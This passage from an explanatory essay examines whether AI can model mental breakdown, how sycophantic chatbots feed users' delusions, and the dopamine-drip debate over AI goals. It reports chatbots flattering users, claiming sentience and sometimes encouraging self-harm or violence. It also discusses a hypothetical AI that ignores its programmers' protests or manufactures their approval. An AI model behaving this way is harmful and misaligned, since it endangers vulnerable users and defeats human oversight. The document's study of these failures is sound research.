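The rule also doesn't explain why delusions last. If the false signal stopped, *V* would fall by a fifth every morning and soon be close to zero, yet many delusions persist for months or years. One could also assume that he gives a weight of 0.6 to surprises that support his suspicion and only 0.05 to those that count against it. Then a single coincidence takes *V* to 0.6, and after four uneventful mornings it is still 0.49. But a model with enough adjustable numbers can fit almost any case, so a good fit is weak evidence until someone tests the model on new data.

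Two different faults can also look the same at a given moment. *V* is about 0.6 after one morning if the man weights errors too heavily, and after four mornings if he has misplaced salience. An observer who measured only *V* couldn't tell which fault he had. If the observer could remove the false signal for a few days, they could tell the faults apart, because the two respond differently.

### Anxious answers from GPT-4

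PARRY and the learning rule contain only what their designers put into them, whereas a language model learns its behaviour from text. Lin (2025), in *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators*, distinguishes between psychologists having a language model play a role, such as a patient, and treating it as a model of how a mental process works. It is easy to move from one use to the other without noticing.

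In a 2025 experiment that Schulz and Scheuber examine closely, Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4 a 20-item clinical anxiety questionnaire. Given only the questionnaire, GPT-4 scored in the range that indicates little or no anxiety in people. When the researchers began with a story about a trauma, such as a car accident or a military ambush, it scored in the high-anxiety range. When they added a relaxation exercise after the story, the score dropped to a level between the two. The researchers attributed the drop to the relaxation.

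In 2026 Wekenborg and colleagues used written scenarios to induce what they called emotional states, such as sadness and anxiety, in several language models. A mindfulness exercise lowered the models' own ratings of these states. They proposed that researchers could pilot psychological treatments on language models before trying them on people. This would have advantages, since a researcher can make identical copies of a model and record everything it reads. They compared the models to rodents used in schizophrenia research, which are informative even though they may not have delusions as patients do.

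Schulz and Scheuber point out that a language model, unlike a rat, has been trained on clinical textbooks, questionnaires and first-person accounts of trauma. A rat that received shocks it couldn't escape may later fail to escape shocks it could, but not because it knows how a helpless animal behaves. GPT-4 could produce high anxiety scores after an ambush story by extrapolating from text about how people answer such questionnaires, without having anything like anxiety.

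They tested this by giving three language models from other developers the texts and a description of what the researchers would measure, and asking them to predict how a person would score. The predictions matched the direction and approximate size of both the rise and the fall, and all three models said they didn't know the study. Someone who knew only the literature on people could therefore have predicted GPT-4's scores. This means those scores can't distinguish an anxious state from a continuation of the text.

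It can't rule out an anxious state either, because a model that did have one might give the same answers. In new runs, the score of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, fell further after the relaxation text than in any forecast. Schulz and Scheuber treat this as a reason to look inside that model, but don't count it as evidence of an anxious state.

The treatment results have another problem. When Wekenborg and colleagues gave the mindfulness exercise to models that had read no emotional scenario, those models' ratings dropped too, by more than half, so a drop after the exercise doesn't necessarily mean that it relieved anything.

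### Training a model on a patient's choices

If the trouble is that the model has just read a description of a state, researchers can train the model instead of giving it a description. In a study from May 2026, Milano and Marocco trained two open models, one from the Llama family and one from Qwen, to make the choices a depressed or paranoid person might make. They used 1,000 examples for each condition. Each example had an everyday situation and four possible responses, and the model learned to answer with the number of an unhealthy one. For instance, when a neighbour looks at your house, the paranoid response is, "They are monitoring my movements. I need to close the blinds immediately."

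The training affected more than multiple-choice answers. When Milano and Marocco had the Llama models complete the sentence "I feel", the most likely word was "grateful" for the model trained on healthy choices and "tired" for the depressed one. The paranoid Llama model assigned 89% probability to threatening interpretations of ambiguous events, compared with 18% for the healthy one. The table shows the average probability that the Qwen models assigned to unhealthy answers on a depression questionnaire and a paranoia questionnaire.

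| Training | Depression | Paranoia |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy choices | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Depressed choices | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| Paranoid choices | 0.23 | 0.92 |
| Random choices | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Negative choices of no particular kind | 0.82 | 0.66 |

General gloominess raised both scores, while training on one condition mainly raised the score for that condition. This is good evidence that the models learned something more specific than negativity. They also behaved differently from a Qwen model without this training that was told to act paranoid, which kept adding that it was only an AI and that the user should seek help.

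But the study still included descriptions of symptoms, which another language model had written from the diagnostic criteria in the DSM. The trained models produced only numbers, but they read responses describing suspicious or hopeless behaviour with every example, and the questionnaires cover the same symptoms. A model that has learned to pick the paranoid answer might have acquired a paranoid way of interpreting events, or it might have learned to play a paranoid character from its training text. The role-play comparison doesn't exclude the second possibility, because the untrained model also produced paranoid text, though with disclaimers. Milano and Marocco acknowledge that no clinician checked the examples and that they didn't examine what had changed inside the models.

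### Cause, alternatives and correspondence

Schulz and Scheuber propose three criteria for good evidence, each adapted from a standard that psychiatry or a neighbouring field already uses.

To meet the cause criterion, the machine's history must have changed it. The best test is to compare the machine with an identical copy that lacks this history, a comparison psychiatrists can never make for a person. Researchers should also record whether the change survives a new conversation. GPT-4's raised anxiety score would not, because it depended on a story in the conversation. Milano and Marocco's training changed their models' internal numbers, so its effects would survive.

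Under the alternatives criterion, researchers check whether anything other than a process shared with people could explain the change. For language models, the most serious alternative is extrapolation from training text. If the change follows something the model has just read, such as the ambush story, researchers can test this alternative with forecasts. If the change comes from training, they can compare the trained model with a "told copy", the original model shown the training examples in its conversation but not trained on them. If the told copy changes in the same way, reading the examples is enough to produce the effect. Milano and Marocco didn't run this comparison. The model might also be playing a character or agreeing with whatever a question states, or a questionnaire made for people might measure something different in a machine.

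How a state arises can matter even when a test shows no difference in people's responses. Schulz and Scheuber cite an experiment in which Olsson and Phelps taught people to fear a picture of a face. Some received a shock after seeing it, some watched another person get shocked, and others were only told that a shock would follow. All three groups reacted to the face when they could see it clearly. When it appeared too briefly for them to notice, the first two groups still reacted, but the group that had only been told about the shock did not.

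The comparison with animals is most useful for the correspondence criterion, which concerns which human process the machine has. In 1967 Seligman and Maier reported that dogs given shocks they couldn't control later failed to escape shocks they could have ended. The usual explanation was that the dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered. But passivity might also be the natural response to long-lasting shocks, and animals with some control might learn to overcome it. Both theories fitted decades of behavioural experiments.

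Amat and colleagues tested the two theories against each other in rats that could stop their shocks by turning a wheel. They silenced a brain region that, according to the second theory, lets the experience of control suppress passivity. Under the older theory, this should have made no difference, since these rats had no reason to learn that they were helpless. But a day later they were as passive as rats that had never had control. Maier and Seligman accepted that passivity was the default. Researchers can't settle such questions by showing that an animal resembles a depressed person or that a machine resembles a patient.

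Schulz and Scheuber sketch a similar experiment on compulsive behaviour. An AI agent learns to earn a reward, and the researchers then make the reward worthless. If the agent keeps trying to earn it, the agent may have a poor record of what its actions lead to, or its habits may be too strong. Switching off the part responsible for the habit should stop the behaviour only if habit is the problem. Nobody has run this experiment, and in most current systems the habits and the record of outcomes are too entangled to switch off separately. Even a clear result would show only that a particular fault can produce the behaviour in a machine, and researchers would still need to study patients to find out whether it does so in people.

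### How 43 studies measured up

Schulz and Scheuber applied the criteria to 43 studies that described a machine in psychiatric terms or induced a comparable state in one.

| Criterion | Met | Partly met | Not tested | Contradicted by the study's own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 11 | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Alternatives (did not apply to one study) | 0 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| Correspondence | 0 | 8 | 35 | 0 |

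Most studies compared the machine with an identical copy, but many measured only a questionnaire score. No study of a text-trained model ran a test that ruled out extrapolation from the model's training text. In twelve of the thirteen studies in the last column, a description, an instruction or a change in the input was enough to produce at least part of the effect.

Only three studies tested a psychiatric theory against its rivals, and none was conclusive. Fradkin and colleagues compared two explanations of disorganised speech in psychosis, and neither alone matched their results. Chalmers and colleagues compared a theory of depression as a loss of connections between neurons with theories based on reward, but they only counted symptoms afterwards and didn't derive each theory's predictions. Schulz's own study of learned helplessness used sixteen pairs of identical models. Both models in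 a pair carried out the same actions and got the same number of rewards, but only one model's rewards depended on what it did. That model later learned a new task faster in every pair. The result is promising because nothing in the input described helplessness, but Schulz didn't run a told copy.

Some of the clearest changes came from agents that learn by trial and error and have never read any text, so extrapolation from text can't explain them. One such agent relied too heavily on its earliest experiences and then learned the rest of its task badly, but no one has matched this change to a human disorder.

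Two language models from different developers coded the studies. They agreed on the overall classification of 41, though less often on the alternatives criterion, and no human checked their work. The audit is also somewhat unfair to the older studies, since nobody had proposed the forecast or the told copy as standard tests when those studies were designed. A rating of "not tested" doesn't mean that the models studied had no state resembling a human one.

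The criteria may also be too strict for theories with a large literature. If a language model did have a process like human anxiety, it would respond to many tests as the literature predicts, but the correspondence criterion would discard those matches because extrapolation could also explain them. Schulz and Scheuber admit that their rule can reject a true match and that they don't know how often. They prefer that mistake to accepting a false claim about patients, which seems right if someone plans to base a treatment on the claim.

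They also suggest a more modest use for Wekenborg and colleagues' proposal. A treatment pilot on a language model could forecast how patients will respond, and researchers would then check the forecast in human trials. The model would need to predict well, but it wouldn't need to be anxious.

### Patients for practice

Colby suggested in 1974 that students could practise on PARRY for hours before meeting a patient. Language models make such practice much more realistic, and developers now use simulated patients to train clinicians and other AI systems.

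According to *PsyInterviewee* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), the facts of a simulated patient's case must stay fixed, and what the patient reveals must depend on how the interviewer behaves. If the patient's profile includes poor sleep but no mention of medication, and the interviewer says, "You told me earlier about your tablets," a poor simulation might agree and invent a prescription. Another might keep its facts straight but reveal no more to a kind interviewer than to an impatient one, which would teach a student very little.

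Their system stores the facts so that the conversation can't alter them, while a separate part tracks how willing the patient is to talk. Over 25-turn interviews with 30 simulated patients, one AI judge gave it 3.96 out of 5 for sticking to the facts, compared with 3.47 for the best alternative. A second judge gave lower scores, 3.11 and 2.50. The interviewers were also AI systems, so the study doesn't show whether human students would learn more from it.

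Simulated patients can at least help to train a machine. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) had a Gemini model interview simulated patients and rewarded it for better interviews. Then 32 psychiatrists played patients, and 15 others scored the transcripts without knowing which model had conducted each interview. The trained model scored higher than the original in 46 of 60 pairs. Its interviews also typically lasted 60 turns, compared with 8 for the original, so it may have partly learned just to keep asking questions. It recommended complete and appropriate treatment in fewer than half of its interviews.

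The psychiatrists who played patients weren't ill and didn't need to be. Medical schools have long used healthy people to play patients in examinations. A simulated patient likewise doesn't need a disorder or a correct theory of one, but it must resemble real patients, including those who don't fit the textbook. Language models are weak at this, since the digital twins tended to give typical answers and missed people at the extremes. A student who practised only on typical paranoid patients might not recognise an unusual one.

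### Does the machine have to break down too?

An AI could model a breakdown without being able to have one. An experimental subject such as the rat needs that ability, because researchers learn about helplessness from what happens to the animal, but the researchers don't need it themselves. Anyone can work out the table of mornings with a pencil, and follow how the man comes to find the curtains significant, without becoming suspicious of the neighbours. An AI could do the same calculation or run experiments on a separate, deliberately impaired system.

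Even the experimental subject might not have to go through everything a patient does. Schulz and Scheuber count any change in how a machine responds as a state, and they ask whether the steps that produce it match those in people. A short program could carry out the misplaced-salience calculation exactly, and there would be no reason to think it found anything uncanny. Someone could object that the uncanny feeling is what matters most about psychosis. If so, the program would still model how the belief grows, but not what the belief is like for the person who has it.

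An AI that models breakdown needs to represent reasoning that it would not follow itself, and we can't assume it will. GPT-4o, for instance, expected people to gamble more rationally than they do. If it made the same mistake with the man and his curtains, it would expect a few uneventful mornings to reassure him.

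## Does recognising a breakdown make a chatbot safer?

People like the man who reads messages in his neighbours' curtains already tell chatbots about such beliefs, and what happens next is the most direct evidence on the safety claim. If the claim is right, chatbots that recognise a breakdown should do less harm than chatbots that don't.

AI psychosis is the informal name for psychosis that begins or worsens in connection with chatbot use. It isn't a recognised diagnosis. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) prefers the term "AI-associated psychosis", which leaves open whether the chatbot caused the psychosis. It reports that most cases start with everyday use and develop slowly, as the chatbot affirms unusual beliefs and the user builds on them.

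López González, in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, describes a young woman who had worked on language models. Three years after her brother died, she hoped a chatbot could digitally resurrect him. It told her she wasn't crazy and was "at the edge of something". Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), in *You're Not Crazy*, report what appears to be the same case, a 26-year-old with no history of psychosis or mania who became delusional.

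### How a chatbot can feed a delusion

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the cost of accuracy. It comes partly from training on people's choices between answers, because people often prefer the answer that agrees with them. If the man writes that a curtain moved just as he looked up, a sycophantic chatbot might praise him for noticing. He may then treat the reply as independent confirmation, although the chatbot has no information about the street beyond what he typed.

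That reply also affects the later ones. A language model processes the conversation so far before it writes, and tends to continue in the same way. Once the conversation includes the chatbot's own remark that the curtains form a pattern, the chatbot is more likely to build on that remark than to take it back.

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) measured how users and chatbots influence each other's delusional messages, using 390,447 messages from the chats of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. A language model labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion. The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which each message that did so makes later ones more likely, with an effect that fades. A user's delusional message had the strongest immediate effect on the chatbot, but that effect halved within about half a turn. The chatbot's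 effect on the user was weaker and lasted longer. The chatbot's effect on its own later messages took two and a half turns to halve and added up to the largest influence overall. On average, this influence on itself roughly tripled the odds that the chatbot's next message would endorse a delusion.

When the researchers removed the chatbot's influence on the user from their model, it fitted the data clearly worse. This supports the idea of a feedback loop, but only in the sense that the chatbot's messages help to predict the user's later ones. A run of sleepless nights could be driving the whole conversation without appearing in the log. The labels were also rough, as most human raters disagreed with about a third of those that marked a user's message as delusional.

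### A flatterer and an ideal reasoner

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot can cause delusional spiraling in someone who reasons well. They simulated a user who always draws the right conclusion from the evidence as she understands it.

Suppose she wants to know whether a vaccine is dangerous and starts out undecided. In each round she voices an opinion, and the more confident she is in it, the more likely she is to voice it. The bot looks at two pieces of evidence and mentions one. The vaccine is in fact safe, so each piece has a 60% chance of pointing to safety and a 40% chance of pointing to danger. If the vaccine were dangerous, the chances would be reversed. With probability *π*, the bot flatters her by reporting whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, making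 it up if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it truthfully.

She assumes that the bot is impartial and updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

new odds of danger = old odds of danger × 0.6/0.4

A report of danger therefore multiplies the odds by 1.5, and a report of safety divides them by 1.5. Starting from even odds, she becomes 99% sure that the vaccine is dangerous once reports of danger outnumber reports of safety by twelve.

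Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds for each value of *π* and counted how many users reached 99% confidence in the false belief. With an impartial bot, almost none did. The rate was already significantly higher at *π* = 0.1, and at *π* = 1 it reached half, because the user becomes convinced of whichever opinion she happens to voice first. As a rough guide, they cite an estimate that *π* is 50% to 70% for leading models.

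Forbidding the bot to make things up reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Suppose the user is in no danger, and a bot that always flatters her but reports only true evidence has two pieces to choose from, each with a 60% chance of pointing to safety. When she voices fear, the bot can report danger unless both pieces point to safety, so she hears of danger 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the time. When she voices trust, she hears of danger only if both pieces point to it, which happens 0.4² = 16% of the time. While she is undecided, she voices each equally often, so she hears of danger 40% of the time, as she would from an impartial bot, and she tends to learn the truth. But if an unlucky run of reports makes her more than about 71% confident that she is in danger, more than half of the reports that follow will support that belief, so they will tend to push her further from the truth even though each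 one is true.

The researchers also simulated a user who knows the bot may flatter her and estimates how often it does. She did much better, though a moderately sycophantic bot still misled her more often than an impartial one. Heavy flattery was less dangerous because she could spot it. A bot restricted to true evidence misled her more often than one that made things up, probably because selective evidence is harder to detect than fabrication.

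The simulated user hears only from the bot, whereas a real one might also have a sister who is a nurse. A false belief about a vaccine also falls short of a delusion, because an ideal reasoner would give it up after enough honest evidence, and the man with the curtains might not give up his. So the model explains how someone could reach a strange conviction without faulty reasoning, but not why they would keep it after being corrected.

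The impartial bot is the most interesting part of the model for the safety claim because it is almost harmless and needs no information about the user. The sycophantic bot has to represent the user's beliefs to find the reply that will please her most.

### How common is the harm?

The best clinical figures come from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) describes an October 2026 *JAMA Psychiatry* study of the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026. The researchers classified 28 of them as having AI psychosis, or about 1 in 7,700. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no record of having used generative AI, a reminder that people can have delusions about a technology without talking to it.

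Among the patients with AI psychosis, 61% were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 29% of those who only had delusions about AI. In 64% of cases, the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms, and in 21% it was the subject of the delusion. It rarely seemed to have triggered new symptoms. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, thinks people in early psychosis are vulnerable because their experiences confuse them and they are "hungry for answers". That is plausible, but it means the illness may lead people to the chatbot, as well as the chatbot making the illness worse.

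These figures describe psychiatric patients at one centre, so they don't give the risk to chatbot users in general. They probably miss some cases, since the researchers could find chatbot use only if somebody had written it down. Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that became known for sycophancy. But during the same period, more people started using chatbots and more clinicians started asking about them. In Harvard's *what to make of ai psychosis* (2026), the psychiatrist John Torous recalls that the wave of patients he expected after reading the news never came.

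In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 700,000 people among a billion users. This is higher than Vanderbilt's 0.013%, but the two figures don't conflict, because OpenAI's covers anyone whose messages show such signs, whether or not the chatbot contributed to them. Some people in any population that large would be psychotic in a given week even without chatbots, so we can't infer cause from the number alone.

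Something this rare is also hard to measure. If a detector wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, which is most of OpenAI's figure.

Chat logs show what happened in individual cases, but not how often such cases occur. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Mehta and colleagues used largely the same material. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and in 37.5% the chatbot told users that they or their ideas had some grand significance. In all but one of the logs, the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise implied that it was sentient.

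Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in about 10%. When users expressed violent thoughts, it encouraged those thoughts a third of the time. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

Most of these people came from a support group for those harmed by chatbots or through journalists, and the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion. They had no comparison group of people who had similar conversations and came to no harm. The correlations within the logs are also ambiguous. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. Romance may keep people talking, or people who are going to talk for longer may be more likely to turn to romance. An experiment could settle such questions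 by randomly giving some vulnerable people a chatbot that encourages delusions, but Mehta and colleagues rule this out as unethical.

### Fifteen models and one script

Researchers can, however, run such experiments on the chatbots. For *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 messages from an invented user, one for each day, and sent them in the same order to 15 models in November and December 2025. A clinical psychologist checked the script.

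On the first day, the user is stressed by work and asks whether companies track his data. On the second, he wonders whether his phone is listening, because the adverts he sees match his conversations. He then suspects that someone is steering his friends, colleagues and family. By day 18, he asks whether their failure to see the manipulation proves that it works. From day 21, he thinks the chatbot itself may have become aware and may be sending him hints. On day 30, he asks whether it is his ally.

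Four trained psychology students rated each reply on a four-point scale. At stage 1, the model treats the message as an ordinary question about technology, and at stage 2 it mentions stress or sleep. At stage 3, it begins to describe the user's state in clinical terms, and at stage 4 the clinical description dominates. The researchers also recorded whenever a model explicitly advised the user to limit or stop his conversations with it or with chatbots generally. There were 449 replies rather than 450 because Claude Opus 4.1 ended the conversation on the last day.

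| Models | First clinical reading | Stable clinical reading | Days on which the model advised stepping away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Day 3 | Day 5 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Days 5 and 6 | Days 10 and 9 | 23 and 24 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant, GPT-5.1 Thinking | Days 7 and 14 | Days 21 and 24 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 3, 4 and 4.1, Claude Haiku 3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Days 21 to 26 | Days 22 to 27, or never | 0 to 9 |
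| Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | Never | Never | 0 |

Sterna and colleagues describe four harmful trajectories, which cover every row except the second. The four models in the last row, which they call delusion co-construction, never introduced a clinical reading, even when the user was certain that he and the chatbot were the only ones free of control. Over the month, these models gave him fewer facts about technology and more emotional support, as if they were responding to his distress. The models in the row above showed delayed and unstable recognition. Claude Opus 4.1 changed abruptly on day 21, when the user first asked whether the chatbot was special. Claude Opus 3 went back and forth and never settled.

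The GPT-5.1 models are the most important case for the safety claim. Both came to describe the user's state consistently in clinical terms, but neither ever advised him to step away from the chatbot. Sterna and colleagues call this recognition without safeguarding. On the days when their clinical reading was stable, the two models scored about 2.5 and 2.7 out of 3 for emotional support, a measure that includes presenting themselves as the user's helper. By then the chatbot was part of his delusion. A chatbot that calls his beliefs a symptom while offering to stay by his side may confirm the belief that matters most to him, that they are facing this together.

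Warmth was not necessarily the mistake, since Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2.4 for support and still advised stepping away on 23 days. But the raters often disagreed about support, so only large differences in those scores mean much.

Claude Haiku 4.5 made the opposite error, which the researchers call premature medicalisation. On day 3, the user had only said that he couldn't sleep because he kept thinking about being watched, and had asked how closely corporations can track people. Haiku interpreted this clinically and advised him to step away. Given that advice, someone with a passing worry or someone in early psychosis might open another chatbot. The first may need reassurance that such experiences are common, and the second may need help becoming willing to see a doctor.

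Every conversation in this experiment was with a man who was becoming psychotic, so an early alarm could never be false. The experiment measured how quickly models detect psychosis, but not how often they would mistakenly see it in healthy people who worry about their privacy. Because the script was fixed, the user got worse whatever the model told him, so the experiment couldn't show whether any reply would have helped. Each model went through the script only once, and developers have since released newer models.

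### Do other tests agree?

Claude Sonnet 4 did best of eight models in an earlier benchmark. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) put each model through 16 conversations of 12 messages, in which a user moves from loneliness or curiosity to a delusion and then asks for help with something dangerous. Another language model scored the replies. On a scale where 0 means challenging the delusion and 2 means agreeing with it or elaborating on it, Sonnet averaged 0.26, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, the worst, averaged 1.34. Sonnet also suggested outside support in most of the turns where it should have. Yet throughout Sterna and colleagues' 30 days, it treated the user's messages as questions about technology.

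Part of the explanation may be how openly the user speaks. *The Psychogenic Machine* tested each scenario in an explicit version, in which the user stated the delusion and the harmful plan, and an implicit version, in which the user disguised them as reasonable requests. Models did significantly worse on the implicit versions. They suggested outside support least often in the scenarios closest to the man with the curtains, which involved delusions of reference, where ordinary things seem to carry a personal message. In those scenarios, models suggested it an average of 0.69 times out of six possible times.

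JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* summarises a test of three versions of ChatGPT. All three often replied inappropriately, though GPT-5 did better than the free product that most people use. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), signs of delusion made GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 more likely to step in, but made three smaller open models less likely to. Claude Haiku 4.5 was more dismissive than GPT-5.5, which stayed empathetic without going along with the delusion.

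*DelusionEval* (Moore, 2026) tested newer models by having them write the next reply in 589 real conversation histories from 18 people who had experienced delusions. When a user had expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, rising to 41.1% when 350 earlier messages were added to the history. The histories include the original chatbot's replies, and a newer model might have responded differently earlier in the conversation. Still, the result fits Mehta and colleagues' finding that a chatbot's earlier messages help to sustain a delusion. Newer and larger models were not consistently better.

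Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychosis*, had a language model imitate Reddit users who had often posted in forums about experiences such as paranoia, hallucinations and feelings of unreality. These simulated users talked to three chatbots for 34 turns, while a classifier scored how much delusion-related language they used, from 0 to 1. The score rose by about 0.02 per turn. When the researchers included the user's current score in the chatbot's prompt, so that the chatbot did not have to recognise the problem itself, the score instead fell by about 0.02 per turn.

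So recognition can improve a chatbot's conduct, at least with simulated users and on a measure of wording, but the GPT-5.1 models show that it doesn't always. The difference may arise because a warning in the prompt works as an instruction to be careful, whereas a clinical reading that a model reaches by itself does not. If so, a standing reminder to be careful might work nearly as well as the score.

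### Why most alarms would be false

A chatbot that acted on signs of psychosis would have to look for them in everybody. Suppose that 0.07% of users are affected, as in OpenAI's estimate, and that a detector is 95% sensitive and 95% specific, meaning that it flags 95% of affected users and correctly passes over 95% of the rest. Among a million users, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
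|---|---|---|---|
| Affected | 665 | 35 | 700 |
| Not affected | 49,965 | 949,335 | 999,300 |
| Total | 50,630 | 949,370 | 1,000,000 |

Only 665 of the 50,630 alarms, or about 1.3%, would be correct. For half of them to be correct, the detector would need a specificity above 99.9%.

A classifier can do well in testing and still raise mostly false alarms among ordinary users. In Shimgekar and colleagues' test, 94% of the posts the classifier flagged were delusion-related, but such posts made up a large share of the test set. If it performed equally well on ordinary users, among whom delusions are much rarer, only 1% to 3% of its alarms would be correct. Even in Moore and colleagues' logs, where people in crisis were common, the researchers confirmed only 82 of the 133 messages that a language model had flagged for violent thoughts.

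A chatbot could wait for more evidence by testing every flagged user again, but the errors in those tests wouldn't be independent. A novelist writing about a paranoid man, for example, would set off the detector every time. If the errors were independent, about 20% of the remaining alarms would be correct after a second test, and about 83% after a third.

The damage from 50,000 false alarms depends on what the chatbot does after each one. It is small if the chatbot only stops praising unusual ideas and asks how the user has been sleeping, but large if it ends the conversation or alerts a doctor. A chatbot that behaved like Claude Haiku 4.5 on day 3 would tell many healthy people that they might be ill.

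### Understanding or rules?

Recognising a breakdown mostly takes predictive understanding, since the chatbot has to see from the first messages where the later ones are likely to go. Responding well also takes some explanatory understanding. Mehta and colleagues note that contradicting a delusion often doesn't work, and the script suggests why. By day 18, the user counts other people's denials as evidence for his belief, so if a chatbot simply argued with him, he would count its denials too. None of the tests shows that a chatbot needs empathic understanding, because they assess what it writes, and it can write a kind, well-judged reply without any grasp of what psychosis is like.

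Some protections don't require a chatbot to understand the user. Moore and colleagues recommend that general-purpose chatbots not misrepresent themselves as sentient or express romantic or platonic interest in users. Developers could add that a chatbot shouldn't tell people their ideas will change the world and should check its own earlier claims before building on them. These rules would apply to everyone, so it wouldn't matter that most alarms are false. In Chandra and colleagues' model, a rule against flattery removes nearly all the danger, and healthy users would benefit from it too.

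Other simple rules are less effective than they seem. A bot that must tell the truth can still mislead by choosing which truths to tell. Giving every distressed user a helpline number is easy, but many of the people in the logs went through repeated crises, which suggests that such numbers don't help everyone. A ban on romance and talk of awakening machines would rule out a lot of fiction. With an exception for fiction, the ban would have missed one of the 19 people, who began by writing stories with a chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of one of the characters.

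Applying even a simple rule takes judgement, because the chatbot has to distinguish a sincere belief from a joke or a story. Moore and colleagues revised their instructions many times before a language model could do this acceptably. A chatbot that always made the distinction correctly would still need a disposition to protect the user, which understanding alone doesn't provide.

Rules are weakest where a dangerous request looks ordinary. Suppose the man with the curtains asks how to find out when his neighbours usually leave for work. He doesn't mention signals, and the chatbot could answer without flattering him or claiming to be sentient. To recognise the danger, it would have to connect the question with what he said about the curtains a week earlier, and have some idea what a frightened man might do with the answer.

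## Can understanding people leave an AI unsafe, or make it more dangerous?

Some chatbots recognise that a user is becoming psychotic but do little to protect them. So even if the safety claim is right and an AI must understand human error to be safe, that understanding may not be enough. It may also give an AI new ways to do harm.

### The nanny and the dopamine drip

In 2012 the psychologist Gary Marcus suggested that an all-powerful computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine. In a similar example from the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, programmers train an AI to treat smiling faces as a sign of happiness, and once it is powerful enough, it fills the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

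Loosemore (2014) argued in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* that such stories contradict themselves. In them, the machine is too intelligent for anyone to stop, yet it thinks that kindness might mean doing something violently against people's will. Most of us would question the sanity of a person who proposed this, so he finds it odd to call the machine superintelligent.

Loosemore's main argument is that the machine would know that many of its concepts have vague boundaries, that its probabilities may be wrong, and that it sometimes has to cut its reasoning short. It would therefore have good reason to believe its programmers when they tell it that the drip is a mistake. He thinks it could carry on regardless only if it followed what he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility and never reconsidered its conclusions. A machine that knew it was fallible but had to act as if it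 weren't would contain a contradiction, and he expects it would notice this and redesign itself.

*Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* supports part of this with an example in which programmers give an AI increasingly difficult requests, from stacking blocks to writing a sonnet and defending its metre. The AI has to work out what each request means. An AI so literal that it took "make people happy" to mean putting them on a drip would have failed much earlier, perhaps by writing a sonnet when asked to stack blocks.

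### Understanding a protest without being moved by it

The usual reply is that the machine may understand that its programmers meant something else and that people will hate the drip. But its actions depend on its goal, and nobody gave it the goal of doing what the programmers meant.

Suppose a machine is choosing between the drip and a shorter working week, and scores each by how many hours a day people would smile. A second machine uses the same score but subtracts 20 points if its programmers object. Both machines initially assign a 50% chance that the programmers would object to the drip, then raise this to 100% when the programmers protest. The numbers are invented.

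| Plan | First machine, before and after the protest | Second machine, before | Second machine, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drip | 24 | 24 − 10 = 14 | 24 − 20 = 4 |
| Shorter working week | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The first machine learns as much from the protest as the second does, and it can admit that it misjudged its programmers. It still chooses the drip because their objections don't count in its score, so it doesn't need a doctrine of infallibility to make that choice.

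However, the reply depends on the goal being a fixed formula that the machine's later learning can't change. If the developers state the goal in words, and the machine uses everything it knows about people to interpret those words, then confusing happiness with smiling is an ordinary misunderstanding, and Loosemore would be right to expect a highly intelligent machine to correct it.

The two sides also disagree about whether having the machine check its plans with the programmers would help. Yudkowsky thought this a very good idea, but worried that a machine told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asks why it would do so without first asking permission. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of the essay, he blames the disaster on a hidden assumption that efficiency outranks every other goal, and argues that designers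 could easily change that ranking. Whether checking helps also depends on how the machine works. If it must get permission before it acts, the check blocks the plan, but if approval only adds points to its score, it has a reason to manufacture approval.

Loosemore thought these dangers were specific to machines built on explicit logic. He preferred systems in which many simple elements adjust to one another until they satisfy a large number of weak constraints, as he thinks human minds do. He wrote that about seven billion such systems already existed, meaning people. But some people are swindlers, and swindlers often understand their victims very well.

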